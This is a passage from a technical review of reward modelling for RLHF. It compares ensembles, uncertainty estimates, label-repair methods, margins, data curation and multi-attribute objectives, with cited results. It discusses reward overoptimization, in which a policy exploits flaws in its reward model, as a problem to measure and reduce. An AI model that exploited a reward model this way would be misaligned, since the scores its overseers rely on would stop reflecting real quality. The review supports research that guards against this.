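| Linear-layer ensemble | 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 |

Adapters save memory but not scoring time. Each adapter changes what the layers compute, so the backbone has to run once per member.

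Zhang and colleagues built three-member ensembles from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Training only the adapters and heads worked poorly because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore first trained the whole backbone with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on a second dataset with human labels. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each response with one from a GPT-3 baseline.

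Ensembles had consistently higher win rates than a single reward model, both in best-of-n sampling (with $n$ of 50, 100 and 200) and in PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA-based ensemble did as well as the full one, and both beat the linear-layer ensemble. In PPO, the LoRA-based ensemble did best, but the full ensemble needed too much memory to be tested.

The team also scored the PPO policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. The LoRA-based ensemble averaged 4.35 (±0.12) and the linear-layer ensemble 4.20 (±0.10), a difference about as large as the uncertainty. The same table gives 4.16 (±0.14) for a full ensemble, which seems to conflict with the statement that the team couldn't run one in PPO. The table has no score for a single reward model, so the only evidence of a gain over a single model comes from AlpacaEval. The LoRA-based ensemble's lead may also be partly due to its training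 schedule, which finished on human labels.

Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference. Penalizing disagreement among members also added little in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with large reward models.

### Errors in the shared backbone

Averaging can't explain the linear-layer ensemble's gain over a single model. If $z$ is the list of features and $w_i$ the weights of head $i$, the mean score is

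$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i^\top z=\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\Big)^{\!\top} z$$

The right-hand side is the score of one head with averaged weights. Under the mean rule, a linear-layer ensemble is thus equivalent to a reward model with a single head, and a developer could merge the heads after training without changing any score. Any advantage must come from how having several heads affects the training of the backbone.

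Taking the lowest score does make a multi-head model different from a single-head one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used this rule with three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and judged the policies with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the policy trained on a single reward model overoptimized. The policy trained on the three-head model avoided most of the decline in gold score and reached scores similar to those obtained with three separate reward models. The three-head model was trained for one epoch, while the separate models were trained for three epochs each, or nine in all.

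However, heads on a shared backbone can disagree only about how to weigh the same features. The difference between two heads' scores is $(w_i-w_j)^\top z$. If the backbone gives a bad response the same features as a good one, every head scores the two equally, and neither the minimum nor a variance penalty will lower the bad response's score. If 90% of the variance in the heads' errors comes from the backbone, the correlation between their errors is 0.9. By the averaging formula in the previous section, even an unlimited number of heads would then reduce the typical error by only 5%.

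This makes it less impressive that three heads matched three separate models. The separate models also started from one fine-tuned language model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of this kind leave many shared errors uncorrected. Ahmed and colleagues' result suggests that a developer who plans to fine-tune one model several times can save most of the expense by training heads instead, but not that heads can replace ensemble members with different pretraining.

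LoRA adapters let members differ in their features as well, but not necessarily by much. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly and suspected that the members were too alike. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks the members' $A$ matrices into one tall matrix and rewards a high value of

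$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it grows when the rows point in different directions. The denominator, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, prevents training from raising the ratio just by making the entries larger. For two adapters with one row each, where each row has length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

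Members whose adapters respond to different directions in the input can still make the same errors, such as overrating long answers. Zhai and colleagues also fit the members' average score to the preference labels, so the objective doesn't require each member to rank responses well, and part of the members' disagreement may have little to do with uncertainty about response quality.

During policy training, they subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, in addition to applying a KL penalty. They argue that the KL penalty is weak where it is most needed. If the policy produces a bad response to which it assigns half the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm in the penalty is negative, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty raises the reward by 0.07. They report that the uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimization on summaries and dialogue, as measured by gold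 models. The gold scores are weaker evidence on dialogue, where the gold model had 3 billion parameters and the reward model 7 billion, although the gold model was trained on more data.

Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative by Ramé and colleagues, WARM (weight averaged reward models), which averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. The developer still has to train several models, but the averaged model needs only as much memory and compute for scoring as a single reward model. It gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize, and WARM can help only by making that score better. Averaging parameters also generally requires models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which rules out the varied pretraining that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

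### Uncertainty from a single model

A single model can estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgments themselves and remains even with more labels. Overoptimization is mainly a problem of epistemic uncertainty, since the policy moves toward responses unlike those in the training data.

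A Bayesian last layer estimates epistemic uncertainty. It keeps the backbone fixed and treats the head's weights as unknown, with a probability distribution that narrows as data accumulate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses this version:

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(z_w-z_l)(z_w-z_l)^\top$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets how narrow the distribution is before training. Suppose there are only two features, $\lambda=1$, and the training data consist of 99 pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. $H$ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because no training pair showed how the second feature affects preferences.

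The formula needs no extra models and adds almost no scoring time. (AdvPO, by a different Zhang et al., also estimates uncertainty from the last layer.) But swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves $H$ unchanged, so the estimate can't detect wrong or contradictory labels. It also depends on the backbone, so a strange response gets low uncertainty if its features are familiar.

Other reward models output a distribution of scores. Yan and colleagues put five heads on one backbone, trained each on a fifth of the data, and had every head output a mean and a standard deviation. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then used its predicted preference probabilities to set a target score $t$ for each response. In the second stage each head draws a score at random from its distribution and pays the squared distance from the target. On average this loss is

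$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+a\sigma-t)^2\big]=(\mu-t)^2+\sigma^2,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero for every response, however badly the mean misses the target. Yan and colleagues interpret a small $\sigma$ as confidence because training gradually shrinks it. As a result, $\sigma$ may be smaller on familiar kinds of responses, but the loss does not train it to match the size of the error.

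*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) instead trains a model to predict quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. The loss is asymmetric. For the 90% quantile, guessing 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and 1 point too high adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the guess. The median serves as the reward, and the distance between a low and a high quantile measures the uncertainty.

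Pan and colleagues then widen or narrow the intervals until they contain at least 90% of the ratings in a held-out set, a procedure called conformal calibration. If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, their ratings will also fall inside the intervals at least 90% of the time. Policy training changes this distribution, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. The method also requires numerical ratings of single responses, which ordinary preference pairs don't provide.

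### How the uncertainty estimates compare

The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, sorts a reward model's predicted win probabilities into bins and averages the gaps between predicted and actual frequencies. *RewardUQ* measures this and ranking accuracy for four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen backbone
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- a policy-derived reward with dropout, which recomputes the score 20 times with random features switched off
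- a Bayesian last layer.

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. They gave every score an upper and a lower bound, and counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals didn't overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

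$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right}+0.2\cdot\text{wrong}}-\frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong}+0.2\cdot\text{right}}$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident about 4 of its 20 errors, it scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. If it were confident about 14 of its errors instead, it would score 0.09 with the same ranking accuracy.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen backbones did much better when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, than from the general-purpose Qwen3 models. With Qwen3 they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the backbone. Most earlier studies had used general-purpose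 starting models, so their lightweight ensembles may have performed below their potential.

The methods differed little in calibration. Their errors were mostly below 0.1, although the bounds from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They ran no reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which estimate best protects a policy.

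Pan and colleagues ranked test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured how well the method predicted the ratings of the least uncertain half. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. The bottom row gives the best $R^2$ that any rival method reached on each dataset.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
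| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |
| Best rival | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |

The quantile model led on all three datasets, narrowly on two, and the ensemble was only slightly better than a random half. But each method was graded on a different half of the responses, and $R^2$ depends on how much the ratings in that half vary. On HelpSteer, the ensemble had a lower squared error than one of the two methods tied for second (0.433 against 0.499), yet a much lower $R^2$. The test shows that the quantile model can pick out responses it scores accurately, but not that its scores are better across all responses. The paper's abstract also claims a reduction in reward hacking, but its main experiments are offline, and the paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

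### Better rankings or a measure of doubt?

Most of these methods estimate uncertainty without improving ranking accuracy. A Bayesian last layer ranks responses by the same kind of score as an ordinary linear head and gives the uncertainty as a separate number. Better calibration doesn't have to change any ranking either. For example, halving every score lowers a predicted preference of 73% to 62%, which may correct overconfidence but leaves the ranking unchanged.

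Yan and colleagues do report a gain in ranking accuracy on their preference test sets, from 74.5% for an ordinary reward model to 75.6% for the score from the head with the smallest standard deviation. The improvement was largest on math (75.3% to 77.1%) and smallest on comprehension (76.4% to 76.8%). But the two models also had different training losses, and the five-head model learned from the predictions of an earlier reward model, so the 1.1-point gain can't be attributed to the distribution of scores. In *RewardUQ*, the clearest gains in ranking accuracy came from starting with Skywork models, and so from the millions of additional preference pairs used to train them.

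Accounting for the reward model's uncertainty can still help in policy training. Yan and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of the most confident head's score and the lowest score among the five heads. After 800 steps of PPO, the policy trained with 40% of the weight on the most confident head scored an average of about 1 percentage point higher across 15 benchmarks than the policy trained on that head alone. On grade-school math, the policy trained on the mixture solved 36.2% of problems. The policy trained on the most confident head alone solved 31.5%, less than the 33.2% the model solved before training.

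One of their controls separates the effect of caution from the effect of accuracy. They replaced all five heads' scores with random numbers and trained policies for 200 steps. Performance fell most with a single random score, less with the lowest of the five, and least with a constant reward. Random scores contain no information about quality, so taking the minimum could not have made them more accurate, but it did make them vary less (the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution has a standard deviation about a third smaller than a single draw). The policy therefore had less noise to learn from.

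## Can wrong or ambiguous preference labels be found and repaired?

An ensemble can also be used to check the training data. If several reward models all score the rejected response in a pair above the preferred one, the label may be wrong, and correcting it could make the next reward model more accurate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used ten reward models to find doubtful labels and tried several ways to repair them. They also changed the training objective in two ways that need no new labels.

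### Ten votes on every pair

The team worked with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, about 170,000 comparisons of an assistant's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and held back a tenth of it for validation. They trained ten reward models on the rest, all from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, changing only the order of the data. Each model $m$ votes on pair $i$ with its score gap, and the team recorded the mean and the standard deviation of the ten gaps:

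$$d_{i,m}=r_m(x_i,y_w)-r_m(x_i,y_l),\qquad \hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_m d_{i,m},\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_m\left(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

The mean $\hat\mu_i$ is the preference strength. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels. For two answers to a question about studying for a test, the mean was −5.86 and the standard deviation 0.75, so all ten models must have scored the rejected answer higher. When a user asked for an outdoor running routine, both responses were short follow-up questions, and the mean was 0.003. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the preferred response refused, the rejected one gave an address, and the mean was 9.16.

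The standard deviation was less useful for finding bad labels, so the repairs rely on the mean. The standard deviation was smallest in the middle of the range and largest at both ends, because the size of large gaps varied from model to model.

To check the votes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of a group with strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength. This is good evidence that the votes contain information about label quality, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases.

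Wang and colleagues then split the training pairs into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths predicted the validation labels less accurately than random guessing, and models trained on the next two were about as accurate as guessing. Models trained on the other tenths had good accuracy, though the one trained on the strongest preferences was not the best. The team concluded that the dataset contains incorrect, ambiguous and normal pairs.

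The below-chance result is weaker evidence of mistakes than it appears, because the lowest tenths consist of labels that contradict what ten models learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on those labels learns the opposite pattern, so it will do badly on validation pairs from the same dataset whether the labels were careless errors or reflected the consistent preferences of a minority.

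### Flipping, soft labels and margins

The simplest repair is to flip the label, which exchanges the two responses in the loss. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, accuracy rose well above its earlier level. This was nearly certain to happen, because reversing every label in a training set reverses the scores a model learns from it. A model that was right 40% of the time therefore becomes right about 60% of the time.

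A soft label gives some weight to the possibility that the label is wrong. With $\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ as the score gap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 2.2 for $\alpha=0.1$, and rises beyond that. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 treats the responses as equal, and setting it to 1 flips the label.

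A margin requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-\hat\mu)$$

(Wang and colleagues print $\hat\mu$ outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training. The usual form, which must be the one they meant, puts it inside.)

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 3 and the rejected one 1, a gap of 2. The table gives the loss on this pair and the size of its derivative with respect to the gap, which determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart or together.

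| Loss | Value | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.13 | widens it, with force 0.12 |
| Soft label, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.33 | widens it, with force 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.31 | widens it, with force 0.73 |
| Flipped label | 2.13 | narrows it, with force 0.88 |

The soft label has nearly finished with this pair, while the margin loss treats it as badly underfitted.

Tests on separate tenths of the data suggested when each repair is useful. On the strongest pairs, training with the plain loss function drove the training loss quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model was learning superficial patterns. Soft labels prevented this, a margin alone added little, and the combination worked best. On ambiguous pairs, a margin helped slightly and soft labels made almost no difference.

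A margin can reduce the influence of a wrong label but does not remove it. If a new reward model gives the pair with a preference strength of −5.86 the same gap, the plain loss pushes the model toward the doubtful label with a force of 0.997. If the team used negative margins unchanged, the force would drop to 0.5 but would still be toward that label.

### Accuracy and policy training after repair

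In full training runs, Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss with four variants: flipped labels, a margin, both together, and soft labels (for pairs with negative strength) plus a margin. They tested each on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

The plain loss and the margin alone reached the highest accuracy on the original labels, peaking at about 4,500 steps and then declining. On the other two sets, their accuracy fluctuated, and the three variants with repaired labels were steadier and more accurate overall. The differences came mainly from validation pairs with ambiguous or possibly wrong labels. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no overall figure for the accuracy gain.

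Wang and colleagues attribute the plain loss's higher accuracy on the original labels to overfitting to noise, but random errors in the training labels can't help a model predict the labels of new pairs. If the flipped labels had been random errors, repairing them should have raised accuracy on the original validation set too. The original labels must have contained a predictable pattern, either a bias that many labelers shared or a real preference that the repair erased.

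The repairs had a clearer effect on policy training. The team ran PPO without a KL penalty, so only the reward model restrained the policy. The policy's divergence from its starting point grew steadily with repaired labels, but rapidly and erratically late in training with the plain loss or the margin alone. GPT-4 judged all four variants significantly better than the baseline on 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but the improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help.

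### Contrastive learning and MetaRM

Wang and colleagues also noticed that their baseline gave preferred and rejected responses very similar features. They added a contrastive loss, which trains a network to give different inputs different features. In the version called SimCSE, the model processes each response twice with different random features switched off, producing $h_i$ and $h_i'$. The loss makes these two more similar to each other than to the features of other responses in the batch:

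$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j')/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between degrees of similarity. The developer adds a multiple of this loss to the Bradley-Terry loss. The team also tried SwAV, which sorts features into clusters and trains the two versions of a response to fall in the same cluster. They applied both methods to the features themselves and to the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. Rewards were more stable during PPO, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies slightly better, with SimCSE on the plain features doing best. The contrastive loss doesn't measure quality, so it can help the reward model tell two responses apart but not decide which is better.

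The other addition, MetaRM, uses meta-learning to prepare the reward model for responses from a policy that has already changed. It needs several unlabeled responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ from that policy for each prompt, and measures how far apart their scores are:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i)-r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each training step then has three parts:

1. Move the reward model's parameters temporarily in the direction that raises $J$, giving $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$.
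2. Compute the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on labeled pairs at $\theta'$.
3. Apply that gradient to the original parameters $\theta$.

To a first approximation, this minimizes $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla J$. It favors parameters at which spreading out the scores of new responses also lowers the loss on the labeled pairs. $J$ rises whenever two scores move apart, regardless of which response scores higher, so only the labeled pairs provide information about quality. For example, if two new responses score 1.0 and 1.2, their term in $J$ is 0.55, and a gap of 3 would raise it to 0.95.

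Wang and colleagues alternated MetaRM and PPO for several rounds. The table compares the policy from the best round with a policy trained with ordinary PPO. The remaining comparisons are ties.

| Task | GPT-4: MetaRM wins / loses | People: MetaRM wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% / 15% | 58% / 18% |
| Helpfulness | 65% / 5% | 67% / 5% |
| Reddit summaries | 62% / 31% | 54% / 27% |

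The differences are large, but the team compared the best of several rounds with a single run of ordinary PPO, so part of the gain may come from the extra rounds. The policies' advantage over the supervised model also shrank after the third round on dialogue and the fourth on summaries. In the fourth round on dialogue, the reward kept rising while this advantage shrank, which suggests that MetaRM had postponed overoptimization.

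### Shared bias and honest disagreement

Ten reward models trained on the same labels provide much less evidence than ten independent judges, because they share many of their errors. Suppose most labelers in a dataset prefer longer answers, and one careful labeler prefers a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one. All ten models may learn the preference for length and score the long answer higher. Flipping the label to match the models would then make a correct label wrong.

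More models of the same kind wouldn't solve this. *CleanRM* (2026) starts from the finding that noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to determine how likely each label is to be wrong. If 70% of labelers choose response A, for example, the other 30% may have made a mistake or may really prefer B, and the labels are the same in both cases. *CleanRM* therefore uses a small set of clean labels for calibration.

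Real differences in preference are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair. Labelers preferred different responses, and more than slightly, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

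They also tested whether a small score gap identifies pairs on which people disagree. They measured this by AUROC, here the probability that a pair on which people disagree has a smaller gap than a pair on which they agree, so guessing yields 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label didn't help. These were single models, not the average of ten, but the result undermines the assumption that reward models give small gaps to pairs on which people disagree.

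A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score detected disagreement better. It learned from every labeler's judgment, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while its ranking accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the Bradley-Terry model's. Multiple labels therefore made disagreement easier to detect but didn't make the rankings more accurate. If 40% of people really prefer the other response, the right target is a soft label with $\alpha=0.4$, because flipping or deleting labels would misrepresent people's preferences.

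### Removing labels instead of flipping them

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, independently tested the voting method and 12 other ways to clean preference data. Their version averaged the gaps of eight reward models trained on the dataset being cleaned, and they compared it with a majority vote of six public reward models trained elsewhere. After removing or flipping the doubtful pairs, they trained Llama 3 8B policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests the repaired labels but not the accuracy of a reward model trained on them. The table shows the average score that another reward model gave the policies' responses.

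| Treatment of doubtful pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove, voters trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Flip, voters trained on the same data | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Remove, outside voters | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip, outside voters | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

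With voters trained on the same data, flipping labels lowered the score on three datasets and left it unchanged on the fourth. Removing pairs brought small gains on three datasets, even though Yeh and Li tried four removal rates and reported the best. Removing the pairs that outside voters marked worked better, raising the score on all four datasets. Flipping those pairs raised it on Anthropic-HH but lowered it on the other three. The scoring model may share some preferences with the outside voters, since all seven are public reward models. But GPT-4o's comparisons also supported removing the pairs that outside voters marked. On every dataset, policies trained on the remaining pairs won or tied at least 65% of the time against policies trained on the original data.

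Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the outside voters had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. Some had correct labels. Flipping the label can't repair a pair with two poor responses, and it makes a correct label wrong.

### Margins from new judgments

Margins have the same weakness when they come from reward models trained on the same labels, because they add no new information about how strongly people prefer a response. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead ask a labeler which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

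$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_{CD}\big)$$

Training treats $\Delta_{CD}$ as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D.

In a test with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of this method was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest alternative on held-out pairs. It also outperformed a model trained with the true margins. Its gains came from weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. Another version, which sampled strong preferences more often, was less accurate on the test pairs but better at predicting the size of the true margins. The strength judgments came from existing numerical scores, so results with human labelers may be worse.

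A margin can also come from the reward model's own language-modeling loss. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for role-playing and keeps its language-modeling head. The margin is the loss on the rejected response minus the loss on the preferred one, so it is large when the model assigns a much higher likelihood to the preferred response. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model in ranking role-play responses. ChARM also adds confident pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabeled samples to the training data, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement.

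Other developers multiply each pair's loss by a weight that increases with the strength of the preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one such scheme, with weights of 1, 3 and 10 for slight, clear and large differences in quality. These weights make some pairs count for more in training, whereas a margin changes how far apart the two responses' scores must be before training stops widening the gap.

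### Large-scale curation

Mislabeled pairs can substantially reduce a reward model's accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2's graded preferences and reached 84.3% on RewardBench. When half the training labels were random, which reverses the preference in roughly a quarter of all labels, accuracy fell to 75.7%. Shifting half of the grades lowered it only to 82.9%.

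*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published effort to clean preference data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models then labeled similar pairs, with the human-checked examples in their prompts. After each of eight rounds, the team tested a reward model on the human labels and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work. The team had trained one of these reward models only on human-checked labels, so the filtering did not simply reproduce the labels being judged.

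The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1, averaged 69.1%, and the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped reached 88.6%. This suggests that flipping labels can help when the decision to flip is based on human-checked labels.

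Liu and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find which parts of the process mattered. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first reward model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison of labeling methods, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when people also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Much of the benefit of human labeling therefore came from giving people the means to check the answers.

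Liu and colleagues also compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models derived from Google's Gemma 2. Their own earlier model averaged 71.2%, and the best variant with a modified loss averaged 71.0%. They caution that this finding may not apply to other model families. The rise from 69.1% to 85.8% with better data is far larger, but that data had both cleaner labels and many more of them. The failure of the 12 million uncurated pairs is the best evidence that quantity alone was not responsible for the rise.

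## Do other training objectives produce more accurate reward models?

None of the modified losses that the Skywork team tried on Gemma 2 did better than the Bradley-Terry loss. They used the same information, one label per pair. Other objectives change what the reward model learns. Some add ratings of individual qualities to the preference labels, and others try to make the model ignore length and style. A growing number of developers train the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

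### Ratings of several attributes

A preference label records which response was preferred but not why. Some datasets also include ratings of each response on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a reward model can learn to predict these ratings by regression, with one linear head per attribute. The ratings also have a fixed scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. But good ratings are expensive. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset with human ratings, covers about 20,000 responses, while preference datasets often contain hundreds of thousands of pairs.

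Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two kinds of data in a method called SMORM. One backbone carries a preference head with weights $w_S$ and a set of attribute heads with weights $W_M$, and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(z_w-z_l)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{rated}}\big[\lVert W_M^\top z-a\rVert^2\big]$$

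Here $z$ is again a response's list of features, and $a$ is its list of ratings. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets, because the two losses interact only through the backbone. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The larger setup used 400,000 preference pairs and 240,000 responses rated by GPT, and the smaller one used 40,000 pairs and the 20,000 human-rated responses of HelpSteer2.

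| Training | Larger setup | Smaller setup |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry only | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Attribute regression only | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint, score from the preference head | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Joint, mean score of the attribute heads | 63.6% | 65.4% |

Attribute regression worked poorly as a replacement for Bradley-Terry training, but adding it to that training raised the preference head's accuracy by 4.6 and 6.8 points. An ensemble of three Bradley-Terry models reached only 71.0% and 65.2%. The next best method was GRM, which adds a text-generation loss to reward training and reached 71.5% and 69.5%. However, the jointly trained model was trained on both datasets and the Bradley-Terry model only on the pairs, so some of the gain may come from the additional text rather than the objective.

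Zhang and colleagues also prove a relation between the heads. If $r_s$ is the preference head's score and $r_m$ the mean of the attribute heads' scores, then for every response

$$r_m(x,y)\;\ge\;c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

with constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ that don't depend on the response. The proof assumes that the features have limited size and vary in every direction, that both heads have reached their best possible weights, and that ratings and preferences broadly agree, which makes $c$ zero or positive. The authors take the bound to explain why policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as policies trained on both heads.

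The bound is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large, and the theorem doesn't ensure that $\varepsilon$ is small. With $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, a preference score of 3 guarantees a mean attribute score of at least 1.3, but with $\varepsilon=2$ it guarantees only −0.5. If the features have limited size, some $\varepsilon$ always satisfies the inequality. A higher preference score also doesn't guarantee a higher attribute score, since it raises only the guaranteed minimum. A second theorem, which is closer to the practical claim, states that with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower squared error than separate training, because each dataset helps to shape the features that the other head uses.

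The policy experiments are better evidence than the theorems. To test on unfamiliar prompts, the team trained reward models on 80,000 Skywork pairs. They kept only the rated responses that also appeared in those pairs, so the joint model, SMORM, had more labels but no extra text. They then optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another dataset and scored it with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With SMORM, the gold score rose throughout PPO and in best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 405. With GRM, it rose in PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling. Training the preference and attribute models separately and combining their scores helped in PPO but did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone in best-of-n sampling, because the weak attribute model lowered the quality of the combined score.

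When the prompts came from the reward model's own training distribution, the plain Bradley-Terry model showed the usual overoptimization, while SMORM's gold score kept rising. A larger Bradley-Terry model, built on Mistral 7B, did not clearly overoptimize on unfamiliar prompts, but SMORM still scored higher. Results from trained policies therefore support joint training, as benchmark results do, but only for small policies and one gold model.

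### Ordinal ratings

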